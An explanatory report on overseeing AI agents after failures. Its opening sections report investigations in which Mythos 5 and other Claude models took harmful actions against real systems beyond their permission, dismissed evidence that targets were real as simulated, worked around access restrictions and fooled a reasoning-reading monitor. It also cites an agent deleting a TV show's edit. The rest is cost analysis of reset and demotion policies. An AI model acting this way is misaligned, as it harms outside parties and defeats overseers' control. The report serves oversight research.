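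On August 4, AISI reported the unsanctioned actions in its own test. A misconfiguration could not explain them, because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. By August 31, Anthropic had paused some of its tests and resumed them in stages. It had also added two faults in the models to its explanation. The models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

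The first review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out and found no other incident as serious as the four already known. The wider search showed that such incidents were rare, but the new explanation for them came mainly from experiments on the transcripts.

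An agent's own account of a failure is poor evidence of the cause, because the fault may also affect the account. In July, Anthropic relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning, where they often described real systems as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79 percent of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

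The researchers then restarted the models from points shortly before their harmful actions, changing one thing at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the real target in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns, and in 67 percent when given evidence that the target was a long-established business. The figure fell to 23 percent with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit instruction from the operator. Opus 4.7 apparently knew that the target was real and assumed it had permission.

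Mythos 5 behaved differently. At one decision point, with stronger signs that the target was real, it acknowledged that possibility in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it acted against the target about as often as before. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40 percent when the model took three turns in between. So the two models had caused similar failures for partly different reasons, and a clearer notice about permission would have helped much more with one than with the other.

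Anthropic also tested related models in two kinds of simulation. One was a hacking exercise that a model could not complete within the rules. The other involved ordinary software and data work that required the model to cross a boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, % of runs | Attempt to cross a boundary in ordinary work, % of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
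| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The behaviour was not limited to Mythos 5 or to cybersecurity. The models' ranking changed with the task. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the hacking exercise and the worst in ordinary work, so an overseer who ran only the hacking exercise would have underestimated the problem. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models also acted harmfully only when they had described at least part of the situation as fake, which it was.

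*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the AISI incident in simulation and reached a similar conclusion about scope. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5, but there were similar results in models from other companies. Replacing a faulty model with a competitor's may therefore leave the same fault in place.

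The software that searches the logs can be misled too. One of Anthropic's monitors, built on Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident when it could read the model's reasoning. It classified the actions as allowed because the reasoning repeatedly said that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. A company that uses one AI model to check another's past work should run at least part of the search on the actions alone.

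Anthropic did not find a single root cause, though one training decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these environments more usable, and the company chose that one. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. The company later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more of these environments. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

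The company later found milder problems outside its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the summer's incidents, with minimal effects on anyone outside the company. But some came from everyday use within the company, so monitoring only the cybersecurity tests more closely would have missed them.

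Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This removes one permission from a whole class of work, which neither a full reset nor a single-step demotion would have done.

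## Calculating when a full reset costs less

The earlier break-even probability of 27 percent came from lump sums for staff costs and damage, which don't account for time. Damage from a demoted agent with a broad fault adds up daily, as does the work left undone by an agent without permissions. Calculating both by the day shows how much the choice depends on how soon somebody finds the cause.

### The break-even formula

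Both policies withdraw the agent's permission to write to production without review. Only a full reset also withdraws the other three, for reading logs, writing to test systems and submitting changes for review. The comparison needs four figures:

- *V* is the value of the work the agent does each day under those three permissions.
- *H* is the average harm it does each day under them if the cause is broad.
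- *T* is the number of days until somebody finds the cause.
- *R* is the extra one-off cost of a full reset.

A full reset loses *V* × *T* of work and costs a further *R*. Stepwise demotion does *H* × *T* of harm if the cause is broad and none if it is narrow. If *q* is the probability of a broad cause, the expected harm is *q* × *H* × *T*, so a full reset is cheaper when

*q* × *H* × *T* > *V* × *T* + *R*

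Dividing both sides by *H* × *T* gives the break-even probability:

*q* > (*V* + *R*/*T*) ÷ *H*

Suppose the three permissions are worth $2,000 a day and the investigation takes five days. With a clearance number of 50, a full reset requires 150 more checked actions than stepwise demotion. If each check costs $100, *R* is $15,000.

The daily harm, *H*, is harder to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads, much as banks calculate the expected loss on a loan. If the agent takes 500 actions a day, a broad fault makes one in 500 harmful, and each harmful action costs ten customers $5,000 each, then *H* is $50,000.

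The break-even probability of a broad cause is ($2,000 + $15,000/5) ÷ $50,000, or 10 percent. After the failure, the company estimated this probability at about 36 percent. At that probability, stepwise demotion has an expected cost of 0.36 × $250,000, or $90,000, over the five days, compared with $25,000 for a full reset.

Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*C*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *C* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If a full reset is the treatment and a broad cause is the disease, *B* is $250,000 − $25,000 = $225,000 and *C* is $25,000, so the threshold is again 10 percent.

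A shorter version for users of weather forecasts is to take precautions when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the probability is above 0.1.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that if doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, they can count the chance of that event twice. An overseer could easily make the same mistake by defining a broad cause as "another failure this week" and then using an *H* that already allows for weeks without a failure. The cause has to be something that exists whether or not it does more damage, such as a model that misreads numbers.

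The formula also includes *R* in the cost of a full reset whatever the cause. But if the cause is broad, the company may have to retest the agent at every level anyway, so *R* is an extra cost only when the cause is narrow. The break-even then becomes (*V* × *T* + *R*) ÷ (*H* × *T* + *R*), which is 9.4 percent in the example. The formula also assumes that harm continues for all five days. If the $50,000 instead represents a one-in-ten daily chance of losing $500,000, and the company would stop the agent after the first such loss, the expected harm over five days falls from $250,000 to about $205,000, and the break-even is about 12 percent. Neither correction would change the company's decision at 36 percent.

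The people who estimate the probability don't need to know any of these costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine several forecasts, points out that the true probability gives the lowest avoidable cost whatever it costs to act. Crude estimates do more harm at some costs of acting than at others. In one of the paper's simulated settings, a plain average of the forecasts did as well as possible when a review cost half the loss it prevented. When the review cost a fifth of the loss, using the average was about 10 percent more expensive than using the best possible forecast. If two investigators disagree and the break-even is low, averaging their estimates may be a poor way to settle the disagreement.

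### Testing each permission separately

The overseer can apply the same formula to one permission at a time. A permission should go if its ratio of value to harm is below the probability that the cause affects it. Its value here includes the cost of earning it back, spread over the days of the investigation. One way to divide the company's figures among the three permissions is this:

| Permission | Value per day | Cost of earning it back, per day | Harm per day if affected | Break-even |
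|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 150% |
| Write to test systems | $500 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 37.5% |
| Submit changes for review | $1,000 | $1,000 | $45,000 | 4.4% |
| All three together | $2,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 | 10% |

This calculation assumes that a broad cause would affect all three permissions. At 36 percent, only the permission to submit changes fails the test. Withdrawing it costs $5,000 in lost work and $5,000 in checks. Keeping the other two carries an expected harm of 0.36 × $5,000 × 5, or $9,000. The total is $19,000, compared with $25,000 for a full reset and $90,000 for stepwise demotion.

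Both fixed policies are special cases of this test. The overseer leaves all three permissions in place if they all pass, which is stepwise demotion, and withdraws them if they all fail, which is a full reset. A full reset therefore costs least only when every permission fails, which can't happen here because the break-even probability for reading logs is 150 percent. The 10 percent figure applies only if the overseer has to choose between the two fixed policies.

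In this case the agent ends up at level 2, so a two-level demotion would have had the same result. Other causes lead to combinations of permissions that are not on the ladder. If the company suspected that somebody had planted instructions in the logs, and the harm from reading them rose to $10,000 a day, the break-even for log access would fall to 15 percent. The overseer would then withdraw log access and the permission to submit changes, but let the agent keep writing to test systems.

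The probability can differ between permissions too. If a broad cause would affect test writes only half the time, the probability that they are affected is 18 percent, not 36. Adding up the values and harms of individual permissions may also give the wrong total. An agent that reads private data, reads text from strangers and sends messages outside the company can leak the data, but withdrawing any one of those permissions would prevent the leak. The overseer should test such a combination as a unit.

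Permissions can also be withdrawn in part. Shajari lists lower quantitative limits, a narrower range of actions and extra approvals as ways to reduce an agent's authority in proportion to the evidence, but does not test them experimentally. A cap of $100 on each balance change might prevent most of the harm and keep most of the value.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for single actions. The operator can allow an action, review it, run it in a sandbox or stop it, and should intervene exactly when the expected loss avoided is at least the extra cost of intervening. The same write operation can be harmless in one customer's system and catastrophic in another's, so a fixed list of dangerous tools works well only if the type of tool alone predicts the loss. In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, controls based on this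 condition reduced the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. Xu and colleagues calculated these losses using pricing rules they wrote themselves, because no insurance claims history for agents exists yet.

Other systems set a threshold without estimating value or harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies a 2004 proposal by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to compare measured risk with an acceptable level. The system counts an agent's tool calls and intervenes when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. On the hardest of four security tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent without reducing useful work. This is a reasonable alternative when an overseer has logs but no cost estimates. But because it detects only unusual behaviour, it treats an unusual run that could cost $50 the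 same as one that could cost $5 million.

### Changing one cost at a time

Each of the following cases starts from the original example, with its break-even of 10 percent, and compares only the two fixed policies.

If the daily harm is $5,000 instead of $50,000, the break-even probability of a broad cause is 100 percent. A full reset would then never cost less, because the two policies would cost the same even if the company were certain the cause was broad. The break-even falls to 62.5 percent if a broad cause would require a full retest anyway. Harm is often this small when people can reverse it, because *H* should include only what remains after repair. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) prices agents' actions this way, by the loss likely to remain after every attempt at recovery. By this measure, a cancelled draft order costs almost nothing, while a signed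 long-term contract may cost nearly its full value.

A small chance of an enormous loss has the opposite effect. If a broad cause creates a one-in-1,000 daily chance of losing $1 billion, *H* is $1 million and the break-even is 0.5 percent. A full reset then costs less whenever the probability of a broad cause is above 0.5 percent.

Interrupting the agent may itself be expensive. Suppose it is halfway through the annual stock count, and stopping would waste $100,000 of other people's work. That raises *R* from $15,000 to $115,000 and the break-even to 50 percent. Once *R* passes $240,000, the break-even is above 100 percent. *R* can easily get that high for agents with no safe way to stop.

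A longer diagnosis lowers the break-even because it spreads the one-off cost over more days. The break-even is 34 percent if the company finds the cause in one day and 5 percent if it takes 30 days. It never falls below *V*/*H*, which is 4 percent. An overseer who doesn't know how long the diagnosis will take should put the average time into the formula. If one day and nine days are equally likely, *T* is 5 and the break-even is 10 percent. Averaging the break-evens for one day and nine days would wrongly give 21 percent.

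A temporary hold on all permissions avoids most of *R*, because the agent regains its permissions without retesting if the cause proves narrow. If *R* is zero, the hold breaks even with stepwise demotion at 4 percent, whether the diagnosis takes a day or a month. On these figures, a hold always costs less than a full reset. A full reset's retesting is worth its cost only if it might reveal a fault that the investigation missed, or if nobody expects to find the cause.

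Having many copies of an agent can also lower the break-even. Ten copies do ten times as much work and, if their shared model has a fault, ten times as much harm. If the company can retest one copy for all of them, *R* stays at $15,000, and the break-even is ($20,000 + $3,000) ÷ $500,000, or 4.6 percent.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Counting harm by the day suits errors that somebody can correct, but some harm is permanent however soon the company finds the cause. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported in October that an agent had apparently deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server and erased months of work a few weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. For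 a permission like this server access, *H* has to include the whole lasting loss, not only the part that falls within the investigation period.

An overseer who treats the decision as final can also miss the value of waiting. Suppose the company wants its agent to merge duplicate customer accounts, a job that takes one afternoon and can't be undone. There is a 20 percent chance that the cause of the earlier failure also affects this job. If it does, the agent will merge the accounts of different customers, and the company will lose $300,000. Otherwise, the job is worth $100,000.

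Going ahead is worth $20,000 on average (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000). Cancelling is worth nothing, so an overseer who considers only those two choices will let the agent proceed. But the company could wait five days for the diagnosis and run the job only if the agent is sound. Even if the delay reduces the value of the job to $90,000, waiting is worth $72,000 on average (0.8 × $90,000).

Including the option to wait also lowers the break-even. Going ahead is better than cancelling if the probability of a fault is below 25 percent, but better than waiting only if that probability is below about 3 percent.

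Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

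Quasi-option value is the gain from learning before an irreversible choice. If the company waited, learned nothing and then ran the job, it would expect to make 0.8 × $90,000 − 0.2 × $300,000, or $12,000. The diagnosis raises this to $72,000, so the quasi-option value is $60,000. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net value of keeping the choice open, which is more useful to an overseer. Here the net value is $72,000 − $20,000, or $52,000, which is the most the company should pay for the chance to wait.

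Maximizing expected value still works when one action has irreversible effects, as long as waiting is one of the options compared. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on work that resists automation, goes too far in concluding from this research that the method fails in such cases. Every figure in the account-merging example is an expected value, and the mistake there was to leave out the option of waiting. The break-even formula already includes that option, because it compares leaving permissions in place with withdrawing them until somebody finds the cause.

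Waiting has this value only if the harm is uncertain and irreversible and the company can expect to learn something, as the OECD notes in its cost-benefit guidance. If the investigation has no chance of success, waiting is worth $12,000 at most, and the company should go ahead now or cancel. The OECD also points out that the costs of a precaution can be irreversible. If a five-day stop would lose the company its largest customer for good, that counts in favour of leaving the permissions in place. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

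Irreversible harm also weakens any policy that waits for a failure before acting. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents under a circuit breaker that stopped them all once their losses reached a set limit. Losses ended 3 percent above the limit when the breaker counted them immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when it counted them late, because each purchase was final before the breaker counted it. A ledger that reserved the likely loss before each purchase kept every run within the limit, as long as its prices were right.

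Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that if review can't intercept an irreversible action, no amount of detection or repair can substitute for preventing it. A payment that leaves the company at once meets this condition, but changes that wait in a queue until a person approves them do not. For the payment, the overseer's best protection is to withdraw the permission before the next attempt.

### When the estimate of harm is unreliable

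The $1 billion example had a break-even of 0.5 percent because the daily chance of the loss was one in 1,000. The break-even rises to 5 percent if the chance is one in 10,000, and to 50 percent if it is one in 100,000. Few companies could tell these cases apart, because ruling out even a one in 1,000 chance with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 days without such a loss.

The problem is worse when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. Suppose that, if the cause is broad, the chance of a $10,000 loss on any day is one in five, and that each loss ten times larger is five times less likely. Each step up in size then adds twice as much to the average as the step before it. The break-even depends on the largest loss that the overseer thinks to include:

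| Largest loss included | Average daily harm | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $14,000 | 36% |
| $10 million | $30,000 | 17% |
| $100 million | $62,000 | 8% |
| $1 billion | $126,000 | 4% |

A company that ran the faulty agent for 100 days would probably see no loss above $1 million, so nothing in its records would lead it to consider the rows after the first.

Real losses from computer failures and attacks may follow a pattern like this. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study more than 150 events that each struck several organizations. An event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely. They measured size mainly by the number of victims, so this ratio is only a rough guide to dollar losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite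 research in which a cyber loss ten times larger is only about four or five times less likely.

Whenever that figure is below ten, the average has no finite value unless something limits the largest loss. The average of past losses then never settles, however many records the company collects. In practice, the amount of money in the world always limits the loss, but Chen and Wang warn that results can vary or mislead depending on where the analyst sets the limit. They recommend methods based on the ranking of losses instead of their average. An overseer could estimate how often a loss exceeds $10 million, which is possible even when the average has no finite value.

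Treating *H* as infinite would not help, because the break-even would be zero and the company would have to withdraw every permission from every agent before anything had gone wrong. Chen and Wang describe the same difficulty in the St. Petersburg paradox, a game in which repeated coin tosses produce an infinite expected prize but few people would pay more than $20 to play.

For AI agents, past averages may also be too low. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that the number of incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025. Over a similar period the worst incidents became more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but if the trend is real, an overseer who counts failures could feel reassured while the expected harm was rising.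 They also expect models based on past claims to lag behind, because the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months.

### Worst-case rules

An overseer who distrusts the estimates can rely less on probabilities by using the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In the original example, the worst result is a loss of $250,000 under stepwise demotion and $25,000 under a full reset, so maximin selects the full reset. It would do so after every failure, however strongly the evidence pointed to a narrow cause. Similarly, *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds that maximin keeps a familiar policy over an untried one regardless of the data.

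Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice, given the true cause. The overseer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. In an example from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the option that ranks first under maximin ranks last under minimax regret.

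Suppose the company's evidence shows only that the probability of a broad cause is between 2 and 14 percent. A full reset costs $25,000, and the expected cost of stepwise demotion is between $5,000 and $35,000. Under maximin, the company compares the worst-case costs, $25,000 and $35,000, and chooses the full reset. Under minimax regret, it chooses demotion, because the largest regret from a full reset is $20,000, if the probability is 2 percent, while the largest regret from demotion is $10,000, if the probability is 14 percent. The company would also choose demotion if it used the midpoint of the range, 8 percent, which is below the break-even probability of 10 percent. With two choices and a range that includes the break-even, minimax regret and the midpoint always lead to the same choice.

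A good argument for minimax regret is that it gives a sensible answer when the overseer has only a range. It also resembles how people often decide when they have little information, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). The same paper raises a serious objection, that adding an option nobody will choose can change the decision.

Suppose the daily harm is $9,000, so that demotion costs $45,000 over five days if the cause is broad and nothing if it is narrow. A full reset costs $25,000 either way. The largest regret is $20,000 for demotion and $25,000 for a full reset, so the overseer demotes the agent. Now the supplier offers a replacement agent for $60,000 and promises to refund all but $5,000 if the cause is broad. The lowest possible cost with a broad cause is now $5,000. The largest regret from demotion rises to $40,000, the largest regret from a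 full reset stays at $25,000, and the replacement has a regret of $60,000 if the cause is narrow. The overseer rejects the replacement but switches from demotion to a full reset because it was offered, even though the agent and the evidence are the same as before.

Neither rule solves the problem of heavy tails. Both need a figure for the worst loss, and the overseer has no better basis for that figure than for the average. Raising the worst case from $10 million to $1 billion increases the average harm in the earlier table about fourfold, but the worst-case loss 100-fold.

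Worst-case reasoning is most defensible when it is used to limit particular permissions. The company can decide which losses it could not survive, or could not justify to the people it would harm, and withdraw any permission that could plausibly lead to one until someone finds what caused the failure. It can apply the break-even test to the rest. The company still has to judge what is plausible, but one frightening scenario no longer determines whether the agent may read logs.

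### Cost structures and the cheapest policy

Each percentage below is the probability that the failure had a broad cause, except in the row on irreversible actions, which gives the probability that the cause affects that action.

| Cost structure | Break-even | Policy with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | Full reset above 10%, stepwise demotion below |
| Small, reversible harm ($5,000 a day) | 100% | Stepwise demotion |
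| Daily one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion | 0.5% | Full reset on slight suspicion |
| Interruption costs another $100,000 | 50% | Stepwise demotion, unless a broad cause is more likely than not |
| Diagnosis in 1 day | 34% | Stepwise demotion in most cases, or a temporary hold above 4% |
| Diagnosis in 30 days | 5% | Full reset, or a hold if the agent can return without retesting |
| Most of the harm comes from one permission | 4.4% for that permission | Withdraw that permission and keep the others |
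| Irreversible action, with a diagnosis on the way | About 3% | Withdraw that permission until the diagnosis |
| Heavy-tailed losses | 4% to 36%, depending on the largest loss included | Withdraw permissions that could cause an unbearable loss, and test the rest one by one |

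## How fixed rules compare over many failures

The break-even formula deals with one failure at a time and needs an estimate of how likely a broad cause is. An overseer who would rather not make that estimate after every incident can apply a fixed rule to all of them. The overseer then has to judge the rule over thousands of actions, by how much human review it uses and how many errors it lets through. Quality control engineers worked out both figures for full reset and stepwise demotion in the 1950s, when they were studying how many parts on a production line an inspector should check.

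### Three plans for a production line

Harold Dodge published the first of these plans in 1943. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes it and the many plans derived from it. In Dodge's plan, the inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are good, then checks only a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the items that follow. As soon as one of those is bad, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

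Suppose that 1 percent of items are bad, *i* is 50 and *f* is one in eight. Full checking then lasts for about 65 items on average, because a bad item sometimes restarts the count. The lighter phase lasts for 800 items, of which the inspector checks 100. Over a whole cycle that makes 165 checks on 865 items, or 19 percent. If *p* is the share of bad items, the general formula is:

share checked = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)^*i*)

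Lieberman and Solomon added more levels in 1955. After another *i* good items at the fraction *f*, the inspector checks only *f*² of the items, then *f*³, and so on. After a bad item, the inspector goes back one level. In 1957 Derman, Littauer and Solomon proposed stricter versions. In one, the inspector returns to full checking after a bad item at any level. In another, the inspector goes back a fixed number of levels, such as two.

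For an agent, each item is an action, each check is a person's review of that action before it takes effect, and *i* is the clearance number. Full checking corresponds to level 0, where the agent needs approval for every action. The agent keeps working at that level, so a full reset takes up reviewers' time but avoids the lost work that dominated the earlier calculations.

The plans also assume the error rate is the same at every level, as it would be if the errors had a broad cause. If the errors all come from one kind of action, the overseer can keep a separate count for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011, reapproved 2021) allows a separate plan for each type of defect.

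### The worst long-run rate of missed errors

An overseer may want to know how bad things could get under each rule if the agent's error rate were constant but unknown. This is easiest to work out if the number of levels is unlimited, so that a successful agent gets less and less checking. We also assume that every check catches any error in the action.

In each attempt at a level, the agent either passes *i* checks in a row and moves up, or makes an error that a reviewer catches and moves down. The probability of passing is *s* = (1 − *p*)^*i*. An attempt takes the same average number of checks at every level, but the rate of checking at each level is *f* times the rate at the level below, so an attempt there covers 1/*f* times as many actions.

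If an error costs the agent one level, then in the long run it must climb from any level to the next as often as it falls back. It climbs in a share *s* of its attempts at the lower level and falls in a share 1 − *s* of its attempts at the upper one. The upper level therefore has *s*/(1 − *s*) times as many attempts, and the number of actions there is larger by the ratio

*s* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*)

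If this ratio is 1 or more, every level takes up at least as many actions as the one below it. The agent ends up spending almost all its time at levels with almost no checking, and practically every error gets through. If the ratio is below 1, the agent spends most of its time near the bottom, where reviewers catch a good part of the errors. The worst case is the boundary between the two, where the ratio is exactly 1 and *s* equals *f*/(1 + *f*). A slightly worse agent would make more errors, but the extra checking would more than make up for them. Solving for *p* gives the worst long-run rate of missed errors with one step back:

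1 − (*f*/(1 + *f*))^(1/*i*)

Under a full reset, the agent can reach a level only by passing the one below, so the upper level has *s* times as many attempts and *s*/*f* times as many actions. The boundary is at *s* = *f*, and the worst rate is

1 − *f*^(1/*i*)

If each level has half as much checking as the one below and the clearance number is 50, the worst rate is 2.2 percent of actions with one step back and 1.4 percent with a full reset. With two steps back, the boundary moves to *s* = (*f* + *f*²)/(1 + *f* + *f*²), and the worst rate is 1.7 percent. Going back two levels instead of one therefore gives more than half the reduction that a full reset would.

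### A case with three levels of reduced checking

No real overseer would let checking shrink towards nothing. Suppose instead that reviewers check every action at level 0, half at level 1, a quarter at level 2 and an eighth at level 3, which is the top. The clearance number is still 50, and 1 percent of the agent's actions are errors. The agent's actions then divide among the levels as follows:

| Level | Share checked | Actions at this level, one step back | Actions at this level, full reset |
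|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.3% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 68.1% | 55.0% |

Multiplying each share of actions by its check rate gives the overall share that reviewers check, about 31 percent under a full reset and 20 percent with one step back. Uncaught errors make up 0.69 percent of actions under a full reset and 0.80 percent with one step back. Over 10,000 actions, a full reset requires about 1,100 more checks and catches 11 more errors. At $100 a check, each extra error costs about $10,000 to catch.

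The gap between the rules depends on how good the agent is:

| Error rate | Checked, full reset | Missed, full reset | Checked, one step back | Missed, one step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.9% | 0.086% | 12.8% | 0.087% |
| 1% | 31.0% | 0.69% | 20.1% | 0.80% |
| 2% | 54.9% | 0.90% | 42.1% | 1.16% |
| 5% | 91.7% | 0.42% | 91.0% | 0.45% |

A very good agent stays near the top under either rule, and a very bad one stays near the bottom. The rules differ mainly for agents in between, which keep earning promotions and losing them. Missed errors are also most common for these agents. More errors are missed from an agent that errs in 1 percent of its actions than from one that errs in 5 percent, because the second agent is checked much more often.

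If the error rate is constant, an overseer can get much the same result as a full reset by moving the agent back one step and raising the clearance number. With a clearance number of 79, the worst rate with unlimited levels is 1.4 percent, the same as for a full reset with 50. In the three-level case, at an error rate of 1 percent, reviewers would again check about 31 percent of actions and miss errors in 0.69 percent.

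### Constant and changing error rates

If the overseer knows the error rate and it never changes, neither rule is worth having. Each check costs the same and has the same chance of finding an error, so either every check is worth its cost or none is. Hryniewicz gives the dividing line, the break-even quality, as

*p* = cost of a check ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of correcting one that a check finds)

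Suppose a check costs $100, a missed error costs $5,000 and correcting an error before it takes effect costs nothing. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 2 percent. For an agent that errs in 1 percent of its actions, the average cost per action is $50 with no checking, $60 with one step back, $66 with a full reset and $100 with full checking. If a missed error costs $20,000, the break-even rate is 0.5 percent and the order reverses. Full checking still costs $100, while a full reset costs $169, one step back $180 and no checking $200. The costs of one step back and a full reset always fall between those of no checking and full checking, because both rules check only some of the actions.

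The same is true of an example that Brown and Rutemiller (1974) use in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* to show the savings from sampling. In their factory, 4 percent of items are defective, and replacing a defective item found later costs $30. Skipping inspection would therefore cost an average of $1.20 per item, less than sampling at $1.36 or full inspection at $1.60.

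If an agent's error rate is unknown but constant, one long trial at the start can show whether it is above or below the break-even point, and the overseer may not need to keep checking after that. Hryniewicz found roughly this pattern for production in long runs whose quality varies from one run to the next. The cheapest plans had a large clearance number followed by very little sampling. Continued checking is worthwhile if the error rate could cross the break-even point.

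Suppose the company's agent makes errors in 0.1 percent of its actions when it works properly and in 10 percent after a bad update. As before, each missed error costs $5,000.

| Cost per action | Sound agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | $5 | $500 |
| One step back | $17 | $102 |
| Full reset | $18 | $102 |
| Full checking | $100 | $100 |

If we ignore the changeover between the two states, each rule leads to smaller losses than no checking when the agent is faulty for more than about 3 percent of its actions. Each also leads to smaller losses than full checking unless the agent is faulty nearly all the time.

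The rules differ mainly in how many errors get through between the start of a fault and full review. Suppose the fault begins while the agent is at level 3. Reviewers check one action in eight, so on average seven errors get through before they catch the first, whatever the error rate. A full reset then puts every action under review. Under the one-step-back rule, three more errors get through at level 2 and another at level 1, which makes 11 in all. The four extra errors cost $20,000. A full reset catches them with about 40 more checks, which cost $4,000, so it saves about $16,000 each time such a fault begins.

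While the agent is sound, a full reset costs about $1 more per action than moving it back one step. A full reset is therefore cheaper overall only if faults of this kind begin more often than about once in 16,000 actions, or roughly once a month at 500 actions a day. A company that updates its agent's model every week might well see faults begin more often than that. A company that has run the same version for a year probably doesn't, and would do better moving the agent back one step.

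A changing error rate also weakens a plan's guarantee. If the rate is constant, Dodge's plan with one action in eight under review and a clearance number of 50 lets through errors in at most 1.9 percent of actions. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still has a limit when the rate changes. In this example the limit is 12 percent, which the agent would reach only if all its errors came while checking was light.

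ASTM's plans require a return to full checking, even if no error has appeared, whenever production stops for more than three working days or the process changes through new materials, retooling or innovation. This is because the good items that earned the lighter checking came from a process that no longer exists. An overseer could apply the same rule to agents and restore full checking whenever an agent gets a new model or a new set of tools. This would help most with the sudden faults that make a full reset worthwhile. If the company returned its agent to level 0 at each update, reviewers would catch the first error caused by a bad update instead of the eighth.

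### Objections to severe rules

A full reset sharply increases the reviewers' workload. If the agent takes 500 actions a day, reviewers go from checking about 63 of them at level 3 to checking all 500 at level 0. The gentler rule only doubles the number, to 125. Hryniewicz considers frequent switching the weakest point of Dodge's plan because it causes organizational problems.

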